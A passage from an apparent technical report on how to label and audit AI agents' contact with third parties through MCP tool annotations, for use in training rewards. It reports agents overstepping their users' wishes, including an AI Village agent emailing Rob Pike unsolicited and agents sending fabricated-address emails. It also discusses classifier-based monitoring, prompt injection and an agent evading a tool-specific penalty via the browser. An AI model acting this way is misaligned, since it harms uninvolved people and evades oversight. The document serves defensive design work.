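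Dropping unannotated tools changes what the agent practises on, a drawback the table understates. If servers annotate either all their tools or none, dropping the unannotated ones removes whole servers. The agent then trains only with servers whose developers annotated their tools, though it will encounter the others after release. *When Neither Side Confirms* estimates that 70% of destructive tools, a category that includes sending messages, have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%, but even at the low end, the training data would lack a large share of destructive tools.

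Leaving the unannotated tools available without scoring calls to them is a mistake, because an agent that loses reward for using the annotated mail tool could send the same email through an unannotated one without penalty.

**Review** gives the best labels and is practical for a small environment. At 20 minutes each, the 1,626 unannotated tools from the npm sample would take about 540 hours, more than three months of full-time work. Language models can do much of the first reading. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, two models from different companies read the code of sampled tools and agreed 89% of the time on whether a tool was destructive, and a third model settled the rest. Identifying third-party contact is a different task, so the developer would have to test the models on it separately.

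Similar tools also reduce the work of reviewing. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different servers, that send email through Gmail. A reviewer who has classified one has a good first guess for the other 17. That guess should remain provisional, because when Tang and colleagues checked a sample of the pairs their system had grouped together, only 85% were functionally comparable.

For most developers, the sensible policy is probably to review every tool in a small environment and to build a large one gradually. The agent gets only tools with a settled label, and reviewers add more as they settle the labels, starting with the tools it is likely to call most. Reviewers can still use the default to identify which tools need a decision.

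### Keeping the collection up to date

A server's developer can change an annotation at any time. Model Context Protocol lets a server specify how many milliseconds a client may treat a tool list as fresh, but this is only a hint, and the list may change sooner. A server can also notify clients that its list has changed, after which they should discard their stored copies, but neither mechanism updates training labels already computed from the old annotations.

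How often annotations change is unknown and can't be determined from the registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. A developer who wants a history of annotations has to query the servers repeatedly and save the replies.

Updates to the registry's other fields give a rough idea of how much attention developers pay to old entries. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers over 89 days. Three quarters of the entries he could follow for long enough never changed. The description changed for 3.3% of servers within 30 days and for 6.9% within 89 days. These descriptions are registry summaries of at most 100 characters, separate from the descriptions of individual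 tools, and Bharti notes that he observed no live tool lists. His result is compatible with annotations staying as they were at release, whether or not they were correct.

Changes were spread very unevenly across servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some way, which would compound to 36% of servers in a month if each change affected a different server. The measured share was 11.9%, because the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. New servers also changed much more often than old ones, so a collection with many new servers will go out of date faster.

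Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version changed their description, packages or address between versions. That is 21% of all 21,643 servers in his snapshot, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data, although the periods and the fields differ. It is more worrying for a label that 4.2% of the multi-version servers moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these were probably ordinary migrations, but the tools behind the new address may not be the ones the developer reviewed.

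The record needs a date as well as a version, because a tool can change while its version number and its hints stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 16 published servers for eleven weeks while holding their versions fixed, and seven of 59 tools began to give different responses. They did not compare the tools' annotations.

Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and periodically sweeping the full catalogue for new arrivals. He also tested concentrating on servers that had changed before, but when limited to rechecking 5% of servers, this method found only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. A training environment can easily do the full sweep by requesting every tool list again before each run and comparing the hashes. A matching hash shows that the declaration is the same,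 but the code behind it may have changed.

Where the developer runs the servers, it is simpler to freeze their code and tool lists for the length of a training run and turn off automatic refresh. The developer can't freeze remote servers, so the training log should store the definition hash with every call to them, so that a call from June gets the hints the server was publishing in June.

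## Auditing declarations against what the tools do

A matching hash shows that an annotation hasn't changed, but the annotation may have been wrong from the start. Checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the tool's code or behaviour. No published study appears to have done this for `openWorldHint`, the hint closest to third-party contact. The large census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* measured only declarations. The closest evidence on accuracy concerns the hints about destructive and read-only tools, and the descriptions that tool authors write for the model.

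### Destructive tools declared safe

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Junwei Yao and four colleagues read servers' source code to check whether anything prompts the user before a destructive call. Their definition of destructive tools includes those that send messages, so it covers many of the tools that matter for a contact label.

The 5.4% figure from the previous section comes from a study that wasn't mainly about the accuracy of declarations, but it bears on it. It is the share of host-tool pairs in which the tool would still run without approval if hosts prompted for every tool not declared safe. Because all hosts would then follow the same rule, the figure is in effect the share of destructive tools that are declared safe and have no confirmation step of their own.

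The labels behind this figure look fairly reliable. A search program flagged tools that seemed destructive, for example because their names contained "delete" or "send", and two AI models labelled a sample of 366 by reading the code. Two people checked 60 of these. They agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools whose destructiveness they felt sure about. In all five disagreements the models had been too strict, counting actions such as renaming a project as destructive. The researchers also edited the confirmation code or annotations of 20 tools to create test cases with known answers, and both models classified all 20 correctly.

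The weak point was the search program, which had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools the researchers found when they listed every tool in 40 repositories. It was more likely to find accurately annotated tools because one of its criteria was a `destructiveHint` of true. Adding the overlooked tools raises the 5.4% to 10.6% across all 41 hosts in the study. This is a lower bound because the estimate treats any tool the program never found as unannotated.

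These figures are low partly because so many tool authors declare nothing. A host that followed the rule would prompt for any unannotated tool, so a missing annotation can't cause it to skip a prompt. The study also estimates that 20% of destructive tools have a destructive annotation but no confirmation step. Comparing this with the 10.6% suggests that when authors did declare whether a destructive tool was safe, they declared it safe in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. This inference is very rough because the 95% interval for the 20% runs from 6.1% to 44%.

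Some of these cases are also differences in definition, since sending an email is destructive under the study's coding guide but not under MCP's own wording. Reading 5.4% as the general error rate of annotations would clearly be a mistake.

### Descriptions that leave out side effects

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. (They are not the Shi and colleagues who counted annotations on popular GitHub servers.) They counted a tool's name, inputs and prose as its description and did not examine the four hints. Their program extracted each tool's code from 2,214 Python servers, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and a language model judged whether the code matched the description.

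Of the 17,030 tools audited, 1,907 (11.2%) had descriptions inconsistent with their code. In the largest group, 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, the description promised something the code doesn't do. Another 24.8%, about 470 tools or 2.8% of all those audited, had undeclared side effects. This category combines heavy use of computing resources, undisclosed changes to stored data or settings, and sending sensitive data to an outside destination. Undisclosed sending is therefore the main fault in fewer than 2.8% of the audited tools, although some tools with a different main fault also send data.

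For example, one tool is described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an external service. An author who thinks of that tool as local would probably set `openWorldHint` to false. If the service only converts the file, the upload would belong under a separate label for sensitive data, not under third-party contact.

Shi and colleagues' opening example, a weather tool that also reports the requested city in an analytics event, is harder to classify. The event's recipient keeps the information instead of returning a result, so on a literal reading of the definition, every weather query contacts a third party. The agent did not choose to send the event and could not have foreseen it. It seems best for auditors to record this kind of telemetry separately.

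Shi and colleagues checked by hand 200 tools that their method had judged inconsistent and 200 it had judged consistent. The method was wrong about eight of the first group and five of the second. They report that it found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools in this test set. In the full collection, however, tools judged consistent outnumber those judged inconsistent by about eight to one. If 2.5% of the 15,123 tools judged consistent were also inconsistent, the method missed about 380 of them. It would then have found only about 83% of the inconsistent tools, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be about 13%. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only five errors. An audit of annotations will have the same problem wherever the tools declared safe greatly outnumber the rest.

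### Why authors get annotations wrong

Many authors probably set one pattern of hints and then adjusted it for individual tools. In the census of 98,291 tools, 76.7% of the annotated servers with several tools used more than one combination of hints, but on the typical annotated server, a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools. If an author forgets to adjust the pattern for the one tool that sends something, that tool gets the same hints as the lookup tools around it. Shi and colleagues found similar repetition in tool descriptions. On servers with more than one inconsistent tool, 66% of those tools had their server's most common fault. The researchers tentatively attribute this to shared templates and habits.

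Authors also misunderstand the fields. Hyunje_kim originally declared the session-creating tool read-only and reconsidered only after OpenAI's reviewers rejected the app. The mistake is easy to make because creating a temporary session doesn't feel like changing anything. `openWorldHint` leaves more room for misunderstanding, since even OpenAI's pages define it in several ways.

An annotation can also become wrong when the code changes. Suppose an author correctly sets `openWorldHint` to false on a private calendar tool, then adds a guest field six months later. The tool can now send invitations to outsiders, but nothing prompts the author to revisit the hint. Shi and colleagues list outdated documentation and gradual feature changes among the causes of inconsistent descriptions, though they did not measure how much each contributes.

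Users are unlikely to report such errors because they rarely see the annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol's March 2026 blog post, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

Tool authors' incentive to mislabel tools to avoid approval prompts is weaker than it looks, at least among open-source hosts. Of the 41 hosts in *When Neither Side Confirms*, 32 have no approval step by default, so there is no prompt to avoid. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, is the only host that uses the annotations more generally to decide whether to prompt. It skips the prompt only for tools marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. An author who wanted `send_email` to run there without a prompt could leave `readOnlyHint` at false, but would then have to set `openWorldHint`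 to false, which would also hide the tool from a contact label.

Deceit is hard to tell apart from neglect. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, a trading tool is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits the order directly. The developer may have planned a confirmation step and never written it, or may have wanted the tool to look safer than it is. The researchers don't accuse individual developers of malice. The motive doesn't matter for counting errors, but a developer who wants to deceive may also disguise the code, which is a reason not to rely only on reading it.

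### Review before publication

Some app stores check annotations before they list a server. OpenAI's guidelines for its plugin directory require developers to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` correctly and to justify each value in detail. Developers whose servers need a login must also supply a demo account with sample data, so a reviewer can try the tools and test the declared values.

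The guidelines call incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection". This is good evidence that many first submissions have faulty annotations, although the guidelines give no count and don't separate incorrect labels from missing ones. They also don't report how many errors remain after review, which a developer choosing tools for training needs to know.

Part of the check is automatic, and software can easily test whether a value is present but not whether it is true. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message requiring each tool to set the three hints "to true or false". In Hyunje_kim's thread, a reply from someone apparently involved in the review process said the aim was for most rejections to become form-validation issues, which would give developers faster answers. But a tool author who doesn't understand a hint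 must now guess instead of leaving it blank, and a collector will record the guess as an explicit value.

Review may also push the errors in one direction, as when ManuelDario set `openWorldHint` to true on every tool after repeated rejections. Other authors who want to pass review probably also worry more about omitting a warning than adding an unnecessary one. For a contact label, that would mean fewer misses and more false alarms. Reviewed servers are a sensible source of training tools, but the developer still has to audit them.

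### An audit procedure

The developer can start by using the combined rule to sort the tools, based on their declarations, into three groups labeled contact, no contact and unknown. Sampling each group separately guarantees enough tools from the small ones. The developer can also limit the number of tools from any one publisher, because otherwise the audit might mostly measure a single template. A keyword search is a poor way to choose the sample. The one Yao's team used missed 265 of 319 destructive tools.

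Two coders then independently read each tool's code, using the definition of contact and its boundary cases. Each coder records whether any call to the tool can contact a third party and, if so, the line of code where this would happen.

The coders shouldn't see the annotation. Shi and colleagues found that their model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When they asked whether a description was consistent with the code, the model found only 47% of the real inconsistencies in the hand-checked sample. When they asked whether it was inconsistent, the model found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. They got the best results by asking both questions and having the model settle any disagreement. A coder asked to confirm `openWorldHint: false` is in much the same position as a model asked the first, more lenient question. It is safer to ask coders what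 the tool does and have a program compare their answers with the declaration.

The coders can be people or AI models. If they are models, a person should check a sample of their labels, and the developer can plant tools whose correct labels are known, as Yao's team did. For example, the developer could copy a note-taking tool, add a line that emails each note to an outside address, and check whether the models detect it.

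#### Measuring agreement

The percentage of tools on which two coders agree can be misleading when contact is rare. If each coder marked 10% of the tools at random, they would both say yes on 1% and both say no on 81%, so they would agree on 82% without reading any code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two models in *When Neither Side Confirms*, 89% agreement on destructiveness gave a kappa of 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. With a chance agreement of 82%, the same 89% would give a kappa of 0.39. A low kappa often means that the instructions are unclear about a common case, such as messages to colleagues. The developer should then clarify the instructions and have the coders label the tools again.

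*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a security study of 20 MCP servers, used a similar design with human evaluators. The evaluators judged each tool from its published metadata, then with its source code, and finally by running it. At least two people labelled each tool, and their judgments matched exactly 83.3% of the time before discussion. Each pair then recorded an agreed label with a reason, and a third evaluator settled the remaining cases. Showing evaluators the evidence in stages is worth copying because it reveals how often each kind of evidence changes their judgment. If an audit's coders rarely change their labels after running a tool, the next audit can skip that step for most tools.

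Source code isn't always available. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry (16.0%) offered a remote address but no package or source repository. An auditor can study those servers only from the outside, and a test call to somebody else's live mail tool may reach a real person. It is usually simpler to leave these servers out of the training data.

#### Running doubtful tools

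If the coders disagree, or the code hands the agent's text to a service they can't inspect, the auditor can run the tool in isolation and see what it tries to send. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which each server runs in a container (an isolated software environment) and a logger intercepts its HTTP requests to outside services. Mail software often uses SMTP instead of HTTP, so an audit for contact should block and log SMTP connections too. A unique string in each test message makes the message easy to recognise in the log.

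Running a server can reveal problems that automatic code analysis misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser that ran the servers detected all nine, while the one that only read code missed all seven written in JavaScript. The test is small, and the difference probably reflects which programming languages the code analyser handled more than a general weakness of reading code. Automated alerts also need checking. Afsar cites a study of MCP security scanners in which manual validation confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts.

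A run in which nothing leaves the container is much weaker evidence. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compare the network access a tool's metadata suggests with the network activity they observe. This is probably the closest existing work to a test of `openWorldHint`, though they infer the declared access from other metadata, not the hint. They managed even a shallow run for only 35 of 100 repositories. For safety, their system also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects, which excludes many of the tools that matter most here. They warn that failing to observe a data flow doesn't prove there is none.

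An auditor looking for third-party contact has to try the inputs most likely to cause it. For `create_event`, that means adding a guest from outside the organisation, with the invitation going to a fake mailbox. If the tool needs an account, the auditor should use a test account with no real contacts.

### How many tools to check

If the coders check 60 tools whose declarations imply no contact and find all 60 declarations correct, they can conclude only that the error rate for such declarations is probably below about 5%. If 5% were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, which is just low enough to rule out a 5% error rate by the usual 95% standard. With 300 correct declarations, the limit falls to about 1%.

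In general, if *n* declarations contain no errors, the upper limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 divided by *n*. Afsar used the same calculation to put an upper limit of 1.53% on partly annotated servers after finding none among 194. Errors in the sample raise the limit:

| Wrong declarations found | Upper limit after 60 tools | Upper limit after 300 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
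| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

These limits assume that the tools are independent draws, which they aren't if many come from the same server. In the extreme case, 60 tools come from 12 servers whose authors each annotated all their tools correctly or all incorrectly. The audit then contains only 12 independent observations, and the upper limit after finding no errors is 22%. Taking one tool from each of 60 servers is better where possible.

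The limits also apply to tools declared safe, where a low error rate can coexist with a high miss rate. The miss rate is the share of real contacts, or in an audit of tools, the share of contact-capable tools, that the label fails to mark. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 tools have declarations that imply no contact, and that 800 of the other 1,000 can contact a third party. After 60 error-free checks, up to 4.9% of the 9,000 declarations, or about 440, could still be wrong. The label would then miss 440 of 1,240 contact-capable tools, or 35%. After 300 error-free checks, it could still miss about 90 of 890, or 10%.

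In this example, the developer would need about 640 error-free checks to show that the miss rate is below 5%. At 20 minutes per tool, each coder would spend more than 210 hours reading, which is a strong reason to use AI coders and have people check a sample.

An audit result also goes out of date. In the registry data that Bharti analysed, between 43% and 51% of the servers that changed in the later part of the study were new. Rechecking only the servers from an earlier audit would miss all of these, so the developer should audit new tools before adding them to the environment.

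### What a declaration implies about a call

An agent may search the web 20 times during a task and send one email at the end, so most of its calls can be open-world lookups even if only a minority of its tools perform them.

As an illustration, suppose that 10% of calls make contact, and that the tool is declared open-world for 90% of those calls and 60% of the rest. For 1,000 calls, this gives:

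| | Makes contact | Makes no contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool declared open-world | 90 | 540 | 630 |
| Tool not declared open-world | 10 | 360 | 370 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a label marks every call to an open-world tool, 90 of the 630 marked calls are contacts (14%), as are 10 of the 370 unmarked calls (2.7%). The label misses 10 of the 100 contacts, a miss rate of 10%, and marks 540 of the 900 other calls, a false-alarm rate of 60%. A developer who heard only that 97.3% of unmarked calls are not contacts might think the label was excellent.

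Odds make it easier to see why the declaration helps so little. Before we check the declaration, the odds of contact are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. An open-world declaration is 1.5 times as common among contacts as among other calls (90% against 60%), so it raises the odds only to 1.5 to 9, which is the same 14%. The absence of the declaration is more informative because it is a quarter as common among contacts as among other calls (10% against 40%), which lowers the odds to 1 to 36.

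The share of marked calls that make real contact also depends on the tasks. With the same declarations, that share would be only 1.5% for a research agent that makes contact in 1% of its calls, and 39% for a scheduling agent that makes contact in 30% of its calls. The miss rate is 10% in all three cases. A developer therefore can't assume that marked calls are equally reliable in different environments.

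The combined rule should do much better, because it excludes read-only lookups. If it still marked 90% of contacts but only 5% of other calls, 90 of its 135 marked calls, or 67%, would be real contacts. The actual share depends on the accuracy of both `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint`, and an error in either can make the rule miss a tool that sends messages.

A single wrong declaration can cause many calls to be mislabeled, even when the audit finds a low error rate. Suppose that 299 of 300 declarations of no contact are right and the wrong one belongs to the agent's main mail tool. The error rate is a third of a percent, but the label could miss most of the agent's contacts with third parties. The developer should therefore review the most frequently called tools individually and sample the rest.

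## Labelling each call instead of each tool

An audit can establish that `send_email` can reach outsiders, but a reward has to score one particular email, which may have gone to the user. Even an accurate annotation doesn't show who received that email, because it covers everything the tool might do. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to change this part of MCP, gives the example of a tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete files. Its author has to declare it destructive, and the declaration then applies even to calls that only read a file.

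### Three tools and six calls

The table shows six calls by the office assistant from the twelve-tool table. The assistant works for a company with addresses at `ourfirm.example`. The last command posts a file's contents to a public forum.

| Call | Declared label | Contacts a third party? |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` to `dana@ourfirm.example`, the user | contact | No |
| `send_email` to a stranger | contact | Yes |
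| `share_file` with a colleague | contact | No |
| `share_file` with the outside accountant | contact | Yes |
| `run_shell` with `ls reports` | contact | No |
| `run_shell` with `curl -d @post.txt https://forum.example/new` | contact | Yes |

All three tools are open-world and not read-only, so the combined rule marks all six calls as contact and is wrong about three. No set of tool-level labels can do better, because any single value for a tool is wrong for one of its two calls. An agent trained on the rule's labels would lose as much reward for emailing Dana the summary she asked for as for writing to a stranger.

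The two emails differ only in the `to` argument, which a program can read. Labelling the shared file also requires knowing who works at the company and what kind of access the call grants. Many services can open a file to anyone who has the link. Doing so doesn't alert anyone to the file, so it seems best to count the later message that sends the link to an outsider as the contact, unless the file also appears in a public listing.

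The shell commands have no recipient argument. For tools that behave differently on different paths, *When Neither Side Confirms* coded the default path for a typical call. This is reasonable for counting destructive tools, but a shell has no typical call.

### From arguments to people

For tools with structured inputs, ordinary code can do most of the labelling. In outline:

```python
def label_call(call, state):
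    recipients = find_recipients(call, state)
    if recipients is None:              # no rule for this tool
        return "unknown"
    people = expand(recipients, state)  # aliases and groups
    if any(p.status == "outsider" for p in people):
        return "contact"
    if any(p.status == "unresolved" for p in people):
        return "unknown"
    return "no contact"
```

Here `state` is a snapshot of the address book, group memberships, calendar events and file permissions from just before the call.

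The first function, `find_recipients`, needs a few lines of code for each tool. For `send_email`, it reads the `to`, `cc` and `bcc` fields. A reply tool may take only the ID of the earlier message, so the program has to look up who was on that thread. Some tools also have a test mode. The coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* describes tools with a `dry_run` argument that the model can switch off, and others that return a preview and a token, and contact no one until the model confirms by sending the token back.

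The program then expands aliases and groups into individual mailboxes. `accounts@ourfirm.example` may forward to the outside accountant, and `launch-team@ourfirm.example` may include someone from an advertising agency. Groups can contain other groups, so the program has to expand those too. It should use each group's membership at the time of the call, because people join and leave.

Comparing the result with a list of insiders' exact addresses is safer than checking only the domain. A test for addresses ending in `ourfirm.example` would also accept those ending in `notourfirm.example`, a domain anyone could register. Even a correct domain test would treat a freelancer with a company address as an employee. With a list, the developer has to decide once whether to include freelancers.

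#### Contact without a named recipient

Suppose the agent moves a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. The call to `update_event` contains only the event's ID and the new time, but the calendar service may email every guest. A program that looks for addresses in the arguments would find none and wrongly label the call "no contact". To label it correctly, the program has to read the guest list from `state`.

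Comments work similarly. On many project sites, an `@` followed by a username notifies that person, and a comment without a mention still notifies everyone who follows the discussion. Assigning a task, requesting a review or editing a shared document can also notify people. For each tool, the developer should find out whom the service notifies, preferably by testing it with dummy accounts, and add those people to the output of `find_recipients`.

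A call's arguments show only what the agent tried to do, and the server's reply adds little. In the current specification from Model Context Protocol (2026), an ordinary reply contains content and an `isError` flag but no standard field for effects. The server may also reply that it needs more input to complete the call, which then can't be labelled until it finishes.

### Shells, web requests and browsers

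General-purpose tools make up a small share of tools but probably a large share of use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. Servers that give access to unconstrained environments, such as a browser or a whole computer, accounted for 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. Tools that act on the world, rather than read or analyse, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools. Downloads count installations, not calls, and the sample leans towards software developers, so the share of calls could be quite different.

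For a shell, the labelling program can start with a list of purely local commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, and label a call "no contact" if it contains only these. Most other commands need interpretation. For example, `git push` doesn't include a recipient, so whether it publishes anything to outsiders depends on the address in the repository's settings and on who can read the project there.

Sometimes the command reveals almost nothing about what the call will do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that `python script.py` might be safe or unsafe depending on the file, so it let the model that reviews its agent's commands read and search the workspace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs it, the classifier judges the code, and it treats a chain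 of commands as one action. Both rules also suit contact labels. In one of the post's examples, adapted from an internal incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command to upload it to GitHub's text-sharing service.

The label for a web request has to depend on who receives the request and what they do with it, which usually means keeping a list of known destinations for each training environment. The request method alone is not enough. GET normally fetches a page and POST normally submits something, but many search services accept queries by POST, and a GET request can leak data through the web address.

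Browser calls are the hardest of the three to label. A click at coordinates (812, 640) can't be interpreted without the page, so the labeller needs a screenshot or the page's structure from just before the click. The labeller may also need text that the agent typed several calls earlier, because in a chat window the call that makes contact may be a single press of the Enter key.

### How an agent emailed Rob Pike

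On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious to receive a thank-you email from an AI agent he had never dealt with. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the published logs of the agent's project.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers and a shared goal. The goal that day was random acts of kindness. The agent found Pike's email address by adding `.patch` to the URL of one of his code changes on GitHub, which displays the author's email. It then used the ordinary Gmail page in a browser. It entered the address in one session, the subject in the next and the body in a third, typing the body with `xdotool`, a utility that simulates a keyboard and mouse. In a fourth session it clicked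 Send and checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. The first and last of these log entries are less than six minutes apart.

No dedicated email tool was involved, and Willison mentions no MCP annotations. If the tool that controlled the mouse and keyboard had been annotated truthfully, its values would have matched those of `browser_click` in the twelve-tool table, which is open-world, destructive and not read-only. The same values would have applied to clicking on the To field, typing the subject and opening the Sent folder. The combined rule would have marked all of these calls as contact, although only the click on Send delivered anything. Setting `openWorldHint` to false would have removed the false alarms but also missed the email.

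Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the team had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register for webmail elsewhere. In training, an agent could likewise use the browser to avoid a penalty that applies only to `send_email`.

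In an earlier AI Village episode, Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks, but they had made up most of the addresses. A message to an address that doesn't exist contacts nobody, so a label based on the call's arguments would be wrong about many of these emails. That label may still be better for training, since the agent shouldn't be rewarded for guessing badly. Storing attempted and delivered contact as separate fields would be sensible.

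Labelling calls as third-party contact would not resolve every complaint about an agent's emails. Willison (2026) criticised an experiment in which an agent running a business often sent its suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders after its own mistakes. Ordinary orders to the same suppliers are also third-party contact, so to penalise only the emergency emails, the developer would have to judge whether they were necessary and permitted.

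### AI models as labellers

When fixed rules can't label a call, a language model can read the call and label it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that this works on a large scale. Claude classified 998,481 individual calls from the company's public API, using the instructions and conversation that preceded each one. It judged that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That category overlaps with third-party contact but can also include actions that affect only the user.

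Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they validated Claude's labels on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved in a call, but it sometimes said a human was involved when none was. A single accuracy figure would not show that the errors were one-sided.

Stein had a model label tools rather than calls, but reports its agreement with people in more detail. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 81% of cases on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. Where they agreed on that, they also agreed on the tool's more specific function 85% of the time, which implies agreement on both for about 69% of tools. Six experts agreed with the model only 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose or narrow, with a kappa of 0.3. That is a problem because a developer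 needs this distinction to decide which tools can have simple rules. In a small environment, it is probably easier to list those tools by hand.

In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, an AI judge scored the risk of executed calls from 0 to 3, and 96.7% of its scores were within one point of a human's. This measure is too lenient for a yes-or-no label, because it counts a 0 and a 1 as agreement. The human annotators gave the same score 91.5% of the time and came within one point 91.7% of the time. When they disagreed, they nearly always differed by at least two points, which suggests that they had understood the call differently.

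*CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether office agents disclose information they should keep private, shows more clearly what errors an AI judge makes. Its judge decided whether an agent's output had used particular pieces of information, and it matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% of cases. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the annotators found that the agent had used the information and the judge did not. The paper reports that the judge missed about 10%, but that is a share of all the cases (roughly 360), including those where the agent had not used the information. If the agent had used it in half of them, the judge would have missed 21% of the real uses. A contact labeller with the same tendency would leave many contacts unpenalised.

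#### What to show the labeller

The coding-agent classifier in Anthropic's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of the calls. Leaving out the prose keeps the agent from persuading the classifier, for example by writing that the user has already approved an action. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from instructions planted in web pages and files. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager actions when it saw both the prose and the results.

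The finished system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

This is a good reason to label contact and permission separately. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A contact label wouldn't have that problem, because an authorised email is still contact. One model could label contact from the calls, and another could use the user's request to label permission. The first model would still need a screenshot to label browser clicks, even though Anthropic's classifier works without tool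 results.

Low error rates can still produce many wrong labels when contact is rare. If 0.8% of calls made contact and a labeller had the error rates of Anthropic's finished system, it would correctly mark about 66 of the 80 contacts in 10,000 calls and wrongly mark about 40 other calls. More than a third of the penalties would be mistakes. Using fixed rules for the structured tools and keeping the model for the rest should reduce these mistakes.

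### What the call doesn't reveal

Even a perfect labeller would mislabel some calls, because the call and reply don't always show whether the tool contacted a third party. Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter that uploaded files to an outside service. Any labeller that read only its description and calls would take it for a local tool. Reading the source code would reveal the upload, but some servers don't publish their code.

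A server can also do less than a call suggests. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that tools may filter out duplicate requests internally without declaring it. If an agent makes two identical `send_email` calls because the first reply was slow, a server that filters duplicates may send one message, while another sends two.

The labeller may not know whether the people or services a call contacts are real. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades in its data took place, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. A developer knows which services in the training environment are simulated, but has to make sure the labeller still treats a simulated customer as an outsider.

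### Annotations that depend on the call

Servers could describe individual calls, since they often have information that the host lacks, such as a calendar event's guest list. SEP-1862 would add a request named `tools/resolve`. Before calling a tool, the client would send the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server would return the tool's definition with annotations adjusted for that call. If the agent planned to read a file with `manage_files`, the server would return `readOnlyHint: true`. A server could return `openWorldHint: false` for an email to the user's own address and `openWorldHint: true` for a change to a meeting with outside guests. Clients would fall back on the original annotations for servers that don't support the request.

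This would remove many of the false alarms in the six-call table, but three weaknesses would remain. The server's author still writes the answer, `openWorldHint` still has several competing meanings, and the answer comes before the call, so it can't show whether a message arrived. SamMorrowDrums also designed the request around permission prompts and would let clients skip the request when they weren't going to prompt the user. A training pipeline has no user to prompt, but it would need the answer for every call that the original annotations leave in doubt.

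SEP-1913, the proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, would add information after the call. Its result annotations include `openWorldHint`, `sensitiveHint` and `attribution`, and a server could set them separately for each item in a list of search results. They mostly describe the returned data. An email tool returns a line such as "Message sent", so the annotations would not identify the recipient.

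In its April 2026 charter, Model Context Protocol left both ideas, annotations that change between calls and annotations on responses, as open questions. A developer who writes the training servers can add a report of effects to each result now, using a custom `_meta` key:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Message sent" }],
  "isError": false,
  "_meta": {
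    "com.example/recipients": [
      {
        "address": "ana@supplier.example",
        "kind": "outsider",
        "status": "accepted"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

This field would list the recipients after the server had expanded any groups, and the training code could read it without interpreting the agent's tool-call arguments. "Accepted" means only that the mail service took the message, which could still bounce. The host should keep the field out of the conversation so that the agent doesn't see its own label. A bug in the server could make both the email and the report wrong, so the environment also needs a record of outgoing messages that is written independently of the server.

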